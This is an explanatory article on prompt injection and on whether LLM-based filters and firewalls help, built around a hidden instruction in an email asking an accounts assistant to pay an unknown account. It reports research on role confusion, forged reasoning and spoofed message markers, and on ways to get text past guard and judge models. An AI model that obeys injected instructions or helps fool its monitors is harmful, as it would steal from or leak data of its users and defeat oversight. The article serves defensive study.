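# Prompt injection against LLM-based filters, and whether a firewall is still worth deploying

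## What prompt injection is and what a filter does

Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and over the past few years businesses have connected them to mailboxes, document stores and payment systems. A plain chatbot that follows the wrong instruction usually just gives an odd answer, but if the model can pay bills, the same mistake can lead to theft.

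Developers often respond by adding a filter, a component that screens what goes into or comes out of the main model (the one doing the user's work). Vendors tend to call the filters they sell firewalls, after the network equipment that decides which traffic may enter a company's computers. Many filters are themselves machine-learning models, so an attacker can try to fool them too, and security specialists disagree about how much protection such filters still provide.

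### One email and where it goes

Suppose a furniture wholesaler gives its accounts department an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads the company's email, sends replies and pays invoices. An email arrives that appears to be from a supplier asking whether its last invoice went through. Below the signature, a paragraph in white type on a white background contains an instruction to pay £4,800 into a bank account the wholesaler has never used. Nobody in the department notices the paragraph, but the assistant still receives it because the software passes on the email's text without its formatting.

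Greshake, Endres and colleagues found in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) that instructions on a web page, invisible to the person viewing it, still affected Microsoft's Bing Chat when the chatbot read the page through a browser sidebar. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV that gets the recruiter's model to approve the applicant for interview.

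Software first splits the supplier's email into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model then repeatedly calculates a likely next token from the tokens so far and adds it to the end. It produces both polite replies and payment commands this way. The tokens it works from are its context. For the wholesaler's model, the context starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to help the accounts department, be polite, and pay only what the company owes. Whatever an employee types comes next.

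The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that can call tools over several steps. A tool is a function that ordinary software offers to the model, and this assistant has tools for reading the inbox, sending mail and making payments. The model writes each request in an agreed format and conventional code carries it out, so the model never accesses the bank directly. The code then adds whatever comes back (the tool result) to the context for the next round. The US standards institute NIST (2025) similarly describes agents as a loop in which the model's output produces results that return to it as further input.

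Suppose an employee asks the assistant to handle the morning's email. The model writes a request to read the inbox, and the code fetches a dozen messages and appends their text to the context, including the white paragraph. The context now holds the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the attacker's instructions in one sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for text that the model should read but not obey. If the model then writes a payment request with the attacker's account number, the code executes the payment, because the request has the same format as a legitimate one.

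The attacker may want something other than money. Greshake and colleagues describe attacks in which an assistant gathers personal data and emails it out. They also describe a worm that spreads by email. A hidden instruction in the email makes the assistant copy that instruction into messages to other people, whose assistants then read it.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The wholesaler's email is an indirect prompt injection because the attack was in content the model fetched, and the employee using the assistant did nothing wrong. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the malicious prompt. For example, if the wholesaler also put its assistant on a public website, a visitor might type text that gets it to reveal its system prompt or promise a discount. NIST points out that the victim of an indirect injection is often the system's own user.

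A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break the rules set by the company that trained it, for instance by getting it to explain how to build a weapon. No one inserts text into another person's context.

Published sources disagree on whether jailbreaking counts as prompt injection. OWASP, a security organisation, classes it as a form of prompt injection in its list of risks for language-model applications (*LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, 2025). The trade publication SC Media reports that OWASP's 2023 description was narrower and tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks, and that the clearer split between direct and indirect injection came later. NIST uses the umbrella term "direct prompting attack" for both jailbreaks and direct injections. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. *PromptArmor*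 (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a filter for agents, also distinguishes the two.

This difference matters when buying a filter, because the same products often screen for both, and a high score at catching jailbreaks is weak evidence that a product would catch the white paragraph. A request for a weapon recipe looks suspicious in almost any setting, but requests to pay a sum into a bank account are routine in an accounts mailbox. The request in the white paragraph is an attack only because of who wrote it and what the employee had asked for.

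### Rules, classifiers and judges

The simplest filters are fixed rules in code, such as one that searches incoming text for phrases that earlier attackers have used. David C advises wariness of such phrase searches, since an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways. Rules work better when they check a fact about an action. The wholesaler's code could refuse every payment to an account that is not on its list of suppliers, and rewording the email wouldn't change whether the account is on the list. That rule would also block payment to an honest supplier who has just changed banks, and it wouldn't stop the assistant from mailing the company's correspondence to a stranger.

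A trained classifier is a small machine-learning model that scores how closely a text resembles an attack, based on what it learned from examples labelled malicious or harmless. The operator chooses a threshold, and the filter flags any text that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless mail. Shi and colleagues compare their own filter with one such classifier, which Protect AI published in 2024.

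That filter, PromptArmor, takes the remaining approach of prompting a general-purpose language model to judge whether a piece of data contains an injected instruction and, if it does, to extract it. The extracted passage often differs from the original in spacing or punctuation, so PromptArmor's code searches the data for the same words in the same order, with any characters in between, and deletes the match. The judging model can be the same one that does the user's work.

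Unlike a phrase list, a judging model can use context. Shi and colleagues observe that some injected text contains nothing malicious on its face, but that the model can still compare it with the user's task. The wholesaler's employee asked for help with email, and one message contains an instruction to pay an unknown account. A careful human reader would question that mismatch, and the hope is that the judging model will flag it too.

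A guard model is any filter that is itself a machine-learning model, including both trained classifiers and prompted judges. NIST says guard models may add some assurance as one layer among several, but warns that attackers can target them and that they may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor.

### Where a filter sits and what it does next

A filter can inspect the user's input, the tool results, or the model's outputs and actions, and where it is placed can matter more than how good it is. At the wholesaler, an input filter would correctly pass the employee's harmless request to deal with the post. It would not check the white paragraph, which arrives later through the inbox. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that retrieval had opened routes into the model where some systems applied no input filtering.

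A filter on tool results checks the email after the code fetches it and before the main model processes it, so this is the natural place to look for indirect injection. A filter on outputs and actions checks the model's reply or payment request before the code sends or executes it. By then the injection has already worked on the main model, but the filter has to recognise a payment that should not happen rather than a cleverly worded attack, and the payment request states the amount and account number in plain fields.

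David C puts more weight on conventional code that limits what the system can do than on keeping bad text away from the model. He also passes on a rule of thumb that doesn't depend on detecting injections: a model processing a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. Applied strictly, this rule would take the payment tool away from the wholesaler's assistant whenever it reads outside mail, which would make the assistant much less useful.

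The operator must decide in advance what happens when a filter flags something. Blocking the whole email is the safest response to a real attack, but it is also the most annoying if the alarm is false, because the supplier's genuine question is lost. Stripping removes the suspect passage and lets the rest through. Shi and colleagues prefer stripping, arguing that outright rejection spoils the user's experience and disrupts later steps, whereas stripping still lets the assistant answer the supplier. However, the filter has to find the whole passage, because any fragment left behind may still do harm.

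The system can also log the item and carry on. Logging will not recover the £4,800, but David C notes that attackers probably have to refine their attempts, so a run of failed tool calls may expose them early. Or the system can hold the payment and ask a person, which suits a firm paying ten invoices a day better than one paying thousands. Operators can combine these responses, for example by logging doubtful newsletters and sending every doubtful payment to a person.

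### Three rates from one hundred messages

Suppose the wholesaler tests a filter on 100 emails, of which 10 carry an injection. The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless emails | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of malicious items that the filter lets through, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. The two rates have different denominators, which is easy to forget when a vendor quotes a single "accuracy" figure. This filter handles 89 of the 100 emails correctly, yet more than half of the 17 it flags are harmless. If fewer than one in ten emails were attacks, the harmless share of flagged mail would be even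 higher.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed, or of attack goals that are achieved. It measures the whole system, not just the filter. If the main model, with no filter, would follow the hidden instruction in 5 of the 10 malicious emails, the attack success rate is 50%. If the filter lets only two of those emails through and the model follows one, the rate falls to 10%. This is half the filter's 20% miss rate because the model doesn't follow every malicious instruction that reaches it.

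Researchers also count successes differently. Shi and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out every step of the attacker's task, which is lenient towards the defence. But they try four types of attack for each goal and count the goal as achieved if any of them works, which is harsh on the defence. This second choice can greatly increase the reported success rate. Suppose there are ten goals, and each type of attack achieves only one, different from the others. Four of the forty attempts have worked, or 10%, but the attacker has achieved four of the ten goals, or 40%.

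### How the problem got its name

People found prompt injection some months before the name caught on. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, the company reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Ten days later, a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, publicly asked whether a "prompt-injection attack" would work on services built around GPT-3. Willison later credited the user with coining the term.

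On 12 September 2022, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed "prompt injection" as the general name for this kind of attack. It discussed examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before, in which text submitted for translation made GPT-3 print something else instead of translating it. The name alludes to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command to the site's database. Within days, Twitter users were hijacking a recruitment start-up's bot, which used GPT-3 to answer tweets about remote work.

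Some people immediately suggested using another AI prompt to detect the attacks. On 17 September, Willison (2022) called that idea fundamentally flawed in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*. He argued that SQL injection has a fix that is certain to work if programmers apply it properly, whereas nobody can establish that a model used as a detector is fully reliable. He considered a defence that works 99% of the time no good, because attackers will look for the other 1%. He also expected false alarms. For example, a translation service with such a filter could not translate an article about prompt injection. He allowed that 95% might be enough for some applications, and that a human check might be necessary where the consequences were especially dangerous.

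Those early attackers mostly typed their attacks directly into the systems they wanted to subvert. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that reach other people's systems through the material those systems retrieve. They demonstrated such attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. They compared letting a model process untrusted retrieved text to letting a computer run arbitrary code, and noted that the attacker needs little technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model.

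## Why a language model can be made to ignore its instructions

### Labels inside the text

To show the model where each piece of text came from, the wholesaler's software arranges the context into messages before every round and gives each one a role label: system for the developer's standing instructions, user for what the employee typed, assistant for the model's earlier replies, and tool for anything the software fetched, including the supplier's email. Models that reason before they answer have another label for that reasoning. Developers call these layout rules a chat template.

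The labels are also tokens, in the same sequence as the words of the email, and the model runs the same arithmetic over all of them. Modern templates use special tokens, which only the template can insert, to mark where each message begins and ends. If an attacker types the characters of such a marker, the software splits them into several ordinary tokens, so the model receives different tokens from those of the real marker. The true source of any passage is therefore easy to find by going back to the last real marker and reading the label beside it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a network with just two layers could do this.

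Training does little to make a large model rely on the role markers rather than the style of the text. In ordinary training conversations, the two agree. User messages carry the user label and sound like requests, while tool results carry the tool label and look like data. A model that went by style would therefore score almost as well on those conversations as one that went by the markers. The difference shows only when the label and the style disagree, as when a tool result contains an email that sounds like a user's request.

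Models also have to learn which label to obey, and some learn it badly. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of incompatible instructions about form, such as answering in a data format and answering in plain prose. Every model followed such instructions more than 94% of the time when nothing contradicted them. When the system message contained one instruction and the user's message contained its opposite, the models followed the system message in 10% to 96% of answers, depending on the model. For three of the eight, an instruction had less influence in the system message than it did when both instructions were in the user's message.

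### What fixed SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack that worked because websites joined a customer's typed text to a database command and sent the two as one string. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command with a placeholder and supply the customer's text separately, so the database can only treat that text as data. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare, after a decade of break-ins pushed developers towards safer defaults.

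Language models have no equivalent of the gap. The assistant can answer the email only if the email enters the sequence and affects the calculation. David C therefore thinks the comparison with SQL is dangerous, because it leads experienced web developers to expect the same kind of fix. He prefers to compare prompt injection to an older flaw, the confused deputy, in which a program uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The wholesaler's assistant is allowed to pay invoices and the attacker is not, so the attacker gets the assistant to pay. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will fully repair it, so an operator has to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

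### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers can still train a model to give some labels more weight than others. Wallace and colleagues proposed such an instruction hierarchy in 2024, and OpenAI's current version ranks system messages first, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool results. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the rule formally. Let *B*₀ be all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the responses that satisfy the instructions of role *i*. The model should go down the ranking and set *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ for each role. If that would leave no responses, it should ignore role *i* and set *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁.

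At the wholesaler, the developer's instruction to pay only what the company owes rules out every response that pays the attacker. Following the white paragraph would pay the attacker, so the model should ignore it. But the rule covers only conflicting instructions. A request in an email to copy the assistant's reply to another address contradicts nothing the developer or the employee wrote, so a model that applied the rule literally would comply.

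Guo and colleagues taught the rule to GPT-5-Mini, an OpenAI model, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. Each task had a high-priority instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and a blank for a lower-priority message. A short program could check whether the model had obeyed the high-priority instruction. A second model, without safety guardrails, filled the blank by testing messages on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revising them based on which ones worked. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that GPT-5-Mini could not score well by refusing everything.

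Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's own fixed set of injections against agents, the score rose from 44% to 100%. The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the models on tasks like those used in training, with bounties for success, and let them refine each attempt. They broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%. Their success per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%, but they made about 52 attempts per task on the trained model, and an attacker who sends email in bulk can make many more. The researchers also trained an attacking model against the finished defender, and the attacker's success rate started low and climbed.

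The training made attacks harder but not impossible, as one would expect, because it only changes how likely the model is to produce each next token. It does not add code that checks an instruction's rank and can block it. The trained model also did slightly worse on typical chat questions, winning 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

### Judging the speaker by style

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated what models use to distinguish roles. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from those numbers. To build a role probe, Ye and colleagues wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in five different role labels, one at a time, and trained the probe to identify the label. Because the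 wording did not change, the probe could learn only what the labels did to the hidden states. For each token, it gives the probability of each role, and Ye and colleagues call the user role's probability "Userness".

They first applied the probe to a chat about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, a model whose internals OpenAI has published. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with its original labels, 83% with every label deleted, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user labels. They then tested four open models on 200 real conversations, with the users' messages placed inside tool labels, where the white paragraph sits. The messages still had a Userness of 76% to 88%, and they scored no more than 20% as tool output in any of the models.

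To test whether this affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to harmful requests. The forgery imitated the target model's reasoning style and concluded that the request was allowed. This was a jailbreak rather than a prompt injection, because the user was the attacker. Without the forgery, six OpenAI models complied with 0% to 4% of the same requests, and with a similar share of standard jailbreaks. With it, they complied about 60% of the time on average. The rate was 17% to 52% for the three GPT-5 models and above 80% for each of the other three.

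Forged arguments succeeded almost as often with irrelevant reasons (60%) as with plausible ones (63%). But when the researchers had another model rewrite the forgeries in ordinary prose while keeping the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is the paper's best evidence that the forgeries work because of their style.

A second experiment was closer to the wholesaler's case. An agent with a file of passwords in its workspace had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload the file. The plain command succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on most models and 26% on gpt-oss-20b. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on every model.

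Forged reasoning is an unusual attack, so Ye and colleagues also tested ordinary prompt injection. They placed the same upload command in 212 wrappers, some of which simply stated that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, they measured the command's Userness before the model generated any text. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts where Userness was lowest and 70% where it was highest. Userness still predicted success after they controlled for the role the wrapper claimed. But 30% of the attempts with the highest Userness failed, so something besides the apparent speaker also matters.

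### Forging the labels as well

The OpenAI models in those attacks date from 2025. In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues published results on newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They studied role spoofing, in which text in a tool result impersonates the user. Their attack combined a convincing style with imitations of the markers that separate messages. These imitations are ordinary tokens, so they should carry no authority.

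A model may refuse a malicious task because it recognizes that the request didn't come from the user, or because it would refuse the task from anyone. To distinguish these reasons, Edelman and colleagues ran each malicious task twice in AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents handle things such as email and calendars. The user requested the task in one run, and the request was in a tool result in the other.

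| Model | Carried out when the user asked | Carried out when injected | Injected as a share of asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

A share near 100% means that the model obeyed the forged user about as often as the real one, not that every attack worked. Claude Opus 5 carried out fewer than a third of the tasks whether the user was real or forged. The test also made the attack easier by allowing any characters in the tool result. An application that removes or alters text resembling a marker would make this attack harder.

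Ye and colleagues had treated style as the main cue models use to judge who wrote a passage, but Edelman and colleagues found that models differ. Misleading style hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. Misleading style fooled GPT-5.4 more often. Training a model to resist one kind of forgery did little to help it resist the other. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to resist misleading style, its accuracy under imitation markers reached 36.2% at best, and it gained nothing against imitations of Qwen's own markers. Training it on imitation markers did not improve its resistance to misleading style. A developer who trains against today's attacks may therefore be moving the weakness elsewhere, which would help explain how a model can resist 100% of a fixed set of injections and still be fooled by patient human attackers.

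Edelman and colleagues propose a detector instead of more training. The software that runs the model has a record of where each message came from, so it can compare that with the source indicated by the model's hidden states, and flag any tool result that the hidden states indicate came from the user. The researchers first tried asking the model who had written each passage, but this was slow, and attackers could defeat it by adding an instruction about how to answer. With that instruction added, one of the two models they tested attributed nearly every injection to the tool, so this earlier version of the detector missed them.

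Role probes worked much better. The researchers trained them on conversations made of random tokens, with no attacks in them, and the probes separated clean from spoofed text almost perfectly. At false-alarm rates of up to 1%, they caught more spoofing than probes trained on actual injections. The method takes little compute, but it requires access to the model's hidden states, which a business that rents a model over the internet usually can't see. It also detects only impersonation, so it misses an attacker who writes openly as a supplier.

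### When the model has the right speaker

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to pay this month's invoices, and an email claiming to be from a supplier says that the firm has changed banks. The assistant can correctly label the email as outside mail and still pay the new account, because taking account numbers from suppliers' emails is part of paying invoices. If a fraudster wrote the email, the assistant has misjudged the request and how it fits the employee's task. Better role labels would not have prevented that mistake, though they would help against a hidden paragraph posing as the employee.

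*The Framing Gap* (2026) reports attacks of this sort on agents that hold a secret access code. The page the agent reads presents disclosing the code as a routine technical step, and the model discloses it while summarising the page. In the same research, a separate model could detect these requests when its only job was to look for them and its prompt described the behaviour. The page therefore contained enough information to detect the attack, but the summarising model did not treat the request as something to check.

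Sometimes a model cannot tell from the text it is reading whether to follow an instruction. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) compares pairs of businesslike emails that differ in a single clause. One makes a neutral request, such as asking the user to confirm a meeting, while the other claims an authorisation that the user may never have given. It also varies whether the user has allowed the agent to act or only to read. Whether the agent should send anything depends on that permission, which is not in the email, so a model can understand the email perfectly and still make the wrong decision.

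Some evidence from inside models suggests that recognising an attack and resisting it are separate. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested models acting as customer-service agents on a mixture of attacks and harmless questions. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a probe could detect attacks from the early layers, but interventions on the hidden states changed the model's eventual compliance most at layer 24. This shows that a readable sign of an attack inside a model does not guarantee that the model will refuse. The attacks came from the user's side of the conversation, so the result may not apply to hidden text in email.

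### What a probe can miss

A probe can show that information is present in a model's hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a clear example of such information in Llama-3.1-8B, the model that followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. Before the model began its answer, a probe could predict which instruction would win with 97% accuracy, weighting both outcomes equally. Part of that prediction was easy, since a classifier that saw only the type of conflict and the phrasing reached 80%.

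They then tried to change the outcome by pushing the hidden states along the direction that the probe had found. On the four conflicts they tested, the model originally followed the system message in 13.2% of intelligible answers. Pushing along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this to only 15.6%. A different direction, the average of four probes each trained on one conflict, raised it to 53%. Three standard ways of training a probe also gave nearly unrelated directions, although all three separated the outcomes well. Predicting a model's behavior is evidently much easier than explaining it. These conflicts were about format and style, and the system and user instructions were both harmless, so injections might behave differently.

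The same caution applies to the claim that role confusion causes injections to succeed. When Ye and colleagues changed the style of the forged reasoning, the success rate collapsed, which is good evidence that style matters. Userness and its counterpart for reasoning moved in step with success, but rewriting a text changes many things at once, and the experiment did not alter the role signal while keeping the text the same. Their probes covered four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and they tested ordinary agent injections on only one of them. Edelman and colleagues also found that probes built using Ye's method were less reliable detectors than their own, which they trained on whole conversations instead of single messages.

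Any such prediction also depends on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's official check requires the agent to fully achieve the attacker's goal. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026), a study of when agents commit to an injection, also counts a transfer to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line, which would still cost the victim money.

### A proof that prevention cannot be guaranteed

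Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to settle by proof whether any amount of training could be enough to prevent prompt injection. They consider models that turn trusted and untrusted text into numbers in the same way, process both together, and use the result to make decisions, such as whether to call a tool. They require semantic-faithful control, which means that the model must make the same control decisions for any two untrusted texts with the same meaning, however the texts are worded or encoded.

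Their argument begins with the fact that a word such as "pay" becomes the same list of numbers whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. If an observer has to guess the source of a piece of text from its representation, and both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

*P* = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. A distance of 0.9 would still leave 5% of guesses wrong. For the deeper layers, where context has altered the numbers, Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains. Their next step is that untrusted text must influence the model's decisions, or the model could not respond to it. Finally, one meaning has endless possible wordings, and training covers a finite number of them. Correct behaviour on those cannot guarantee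 correct behaviour on the rest.

The argument depends mostly on this last step, which shows that a guarantee is missing. It does not show that any particular model can be defeated by some wording, or how hard that wording would be for an attacker to find. In the paper's own small trial, two models refused all five injection techniques.

Semantic-faithful control also falls short of what the wholesaler needs, because an assistant that obeyed every email, however worded, would satisfy it perfectly. Pant and colleagues say that attackers can forge the markers between messages exactly, whereas Edelman and colleagues describe templates in which a forged marker is encoded as different tokens from a real one. With such templates, the input contains enough information to identify the true source, but the model has not learned to rely on it.

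These objections still leave a modest and useful claim, that training alone offers no proof of safety while trusted and untrusted text share one process. Pant and colleagues exempt designs that enforce a separation, such as processing the two kinds of text separately or blocking untrusted text from the parts of the model that make control decisions. They also exempt systems in which something outside the model decides whether an action may go ahead. The wholesaler's list of approved suppliers is such a check, because the code that applies it never interprets the email. A guard model has to interpret the email, and it does so through the same kind of shared sequence.

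## Why a model that guards another model has the same weakness

If the wholesaler puts a guard model between the inbox and the assistant, the white paragraph reaches the guard first. In *Same Model, Different Hat*, written for the security vendor HiddenLayer, McCauley and Schulz (2025) claim that they got attacks past the judge models in OpenAI's Guardrails, a set of filters for developers. They also claim that a vulnerable model is still vulnerable when it is used as a judge.

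This reasoning applies to a judge that follows instructions in the email. But some guards can't follow instructions and still miss attacks, and every guard has a simpler job than the assistant. A guard adds less protection if it tends to fail on the same emails as the assistant.

### Four ways past a guard

A prompted judge has its instructions and the suspect email in the same context, so the email can redirect it. At the wholesaler, the white paragraph might include a few lines meant for any model that checks the mail. The judge then follows those lines and labels the email harmless instead of assessing the payment instruction. The role confusion that leads an assistant to treat a stranger's text as its user's could affect a judge too.

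*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested this by adding a passage aimed at judge models to about 210 malicious texts. The judge, the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, missed 81% of the texts with the passage, up from 71% without it. The same passage cut the miss rates of two trained classifiers, from 56% to 4% for Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and from 68% to 19% for one from Protect AI, presumably because it resembled attacks in their training data. Text written to fool one kind of guard may therefore be easier for another kind to detect.

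Attacks can be much more effective when they suit a particular guard. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) found, for each of five safety guards, a type of attack that made the guard pass at least 93% of the items it otherwise flagged.

An attacker can't redirect a small classifier the way they can redirect a judge, because the classifier only produces a score and doesn't follow instructions. But the classifier can still give an attack a low score. The wholesaler's attacker might write the payment instruction in the same dull language as the supplier's real messages, and a classifier trained on obvious attacks would pass it. Researchers showed in 2017 that an attacker could fool an image classifier and its detector at the same time, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the same pattern for prompt injection.

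Biswas tested what the classifiers respond to by giving them instructions that override a model's task but contain nothing harmful. Protect AI's classifier gave these instructions an average score of 0.52 alone and 0.07 inside an ordinary document. To check whether the extra length explained the drop, Biswas surrounded the instructions with 600 characters of either coherent text or meaningless padding. The average was 0.007 with the coherent text and 0.600 with the padding, so normal business prose around an instruction hides it from this classifier. Prompt Guard 2 scored the same instructions close to zero with or without a document around them, and reacted somewhat more to harmful wording.

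The paper's title refers to another result, that missed attacks had average scores within about 0.01 of zero. This is less remarkable than it sounds because Biswas had set every threshold at 0.028 or lower to limit false alarms, so an attack had to score almost zero to count as missed. The scores across all attacks, caught and missed, are more informative. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 gave the 150 task-overriding injections an average score of about 0.003, so sending middling scores to a person for review would rarely catch such an attack.

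An attack can also get through because the guard lacks context. Suppose an email openly asks the assistant to send last month's statement to the supplier's new accountant. That request is normal if the employee has been discussing the statement with the supplier, but suspicious if the employee only asked for a summary of the morning's emails. A guard that sees the email without the employee's request can't distinguish these cases, however well it understands the wording.

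Giving the guard the employee's request helps only if the guard can use it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested this with Sheltron, a small classifier with an input slot for the user's goal. On AgentDojo, adding the request made Sheltron better overall at ranking injected tool results above harmless ones. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless results, the share of injections it caught fell from 20% to 9%. On τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for a shop and an airline, adding the request raised the false alarm rate at the default threshold from 4% to 70%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use of the slot, so the classifier may never have learned to use a request.

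Liu also gave the request to two prompted judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They caught 54% to 78% of the injections in the two simulations, at the same 1% false-alarm rate. Detection also depends on what the judge is prompted to find. Liu asked the judges whether the text was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. On another benchmark, the Qwen judge caught more than 60% of attacks involving code, but only 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu did not try other prompts, so part of that gap may come from this prompt's wording.

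The guard may process an email differently from the assistant. Many small classifiers accept only 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred words. If the software discards everything after that, the guard can pass a long email thread without processing the end of it, while the assistant receives the whole thread. Splitting the thread into pieces avoids this, but may separate an instruction from the sentences that would make it suspicious. The guard may also understand less than the assistant, since a large model can often decode a simple cipher or follow a language that a small classifier handles poorly.

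The layout of a text can also cause a guard to raise false alarms. PIGuard, another small classifier, gave its highest attack score to a harmless tool result confirming a password change. When Liu removed the field labels from AgentDojo's tool results, leaving only the values, PIGuard's false-alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and the share of attacks it caught barely changed. A business can therefore improve a guard by changing how the software presents the text, without retraining the guard.

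A larger guard would decode more ciphers and understand more languages, but a guard that can understand a hidden instruction can also follow it. In Biswas's tests, the Qwen judge missed fewer direct attacks than any of the classifiers, but it was the only guard that performed worse with the added passage.

### What a guard does not inherit

The assistant has to work out what the employee wants and choose among replies, searches and payments. A judge only has to answer one question, and the software around it can ignore any other output. Liu and Biswas both had their judges answer yes or no, and took the score from the probabilities of those two answers. An email that completely redirects such a judge can at worst cause a wrong verdict on that email, because the judge has no tools to pay anyone or send mail. A judge that extracts passages for deletion, as PromptArmor does, is less restricted,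 and an attacker might get it to delete the supplier's genuine question.

The attacker also needs the filter to give a particular wrong verdict on a text that still works on the assistant. These aims can conflict. Wording bland enough to pass a classifier may be too weak to distract the assistant from its task, and a classifier may flag an elaborate passage aimed at a judge as an attack.

Giving a judge model a narrow task can help even when the underlying model is no better than the assistant's. In *The Framing Gap*, for example, a separate model spotted requests that the summarising model had missed. A judge can treat all the text in an email as evidence, while the assistant has to treat some of it as relevant to its next action.

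Developers can also train a guard specifically to detect injections. In Liu's comparison of fifteen detectors and two judges, a 308-million-parameter classifier by Horizon-Labs performed best in both simulations. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 82% of injections on AgentDojo and all of them on τ-bench, beating judges more than twenty times its size. Its training data included documents and tool results with planted instructions. Liu searched the relevant parts of that data and found no exact copies of the benchmarks' attacks.

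This advantage depends on the deployed guard receiving inputs like those in its training data. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of parts of tool results. PIGuard caught 52% of the tool results containing attacks it had trained on and 56% of those containing attacks it had not. Training on an attack evidently did little to help PIGuard detect it inside a tool result.

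### A theorem about filters weaker than their models

None of these experiments can show whether a better guard would solve the problem. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if a standard kind of cryptographic puzzle is secure, there are some language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish certain adversarial prompts from harmless ones. A revised version was published in 2026 as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

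They treat a language model as an algorithm that gives each possible next token a probability. To represent harmless prompts, they use another language model, *G*, which writes the kind of prompt that the filter ought to accept. For the wholesaler, *G* could write ordinary supplier emails. *G* is not secret, but it must have high entropy, which measures how unpredictable its prompts are:

*H*(*G*) = average of −log₂ *P*(*z*)

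Here *P*(*z*) is the probability that *G* writes prompt *z*, and the average is over the prompts *G* writes. If *G* could write only eight emails, all equally likely, its entropy would be 3 bits. That would be too little to hide an attack, and a filter could keep a list of the eight emails.

The filter can be any algorithm that accepts or rejects a prompt. Its developers may send test prompts to the main model while training the filter, but the filter cannot access the model's internals when in use. It must accept nearly everything *G* writes, since a filter that rejected everything would be safe but useless. It must also run much faster than the main model.

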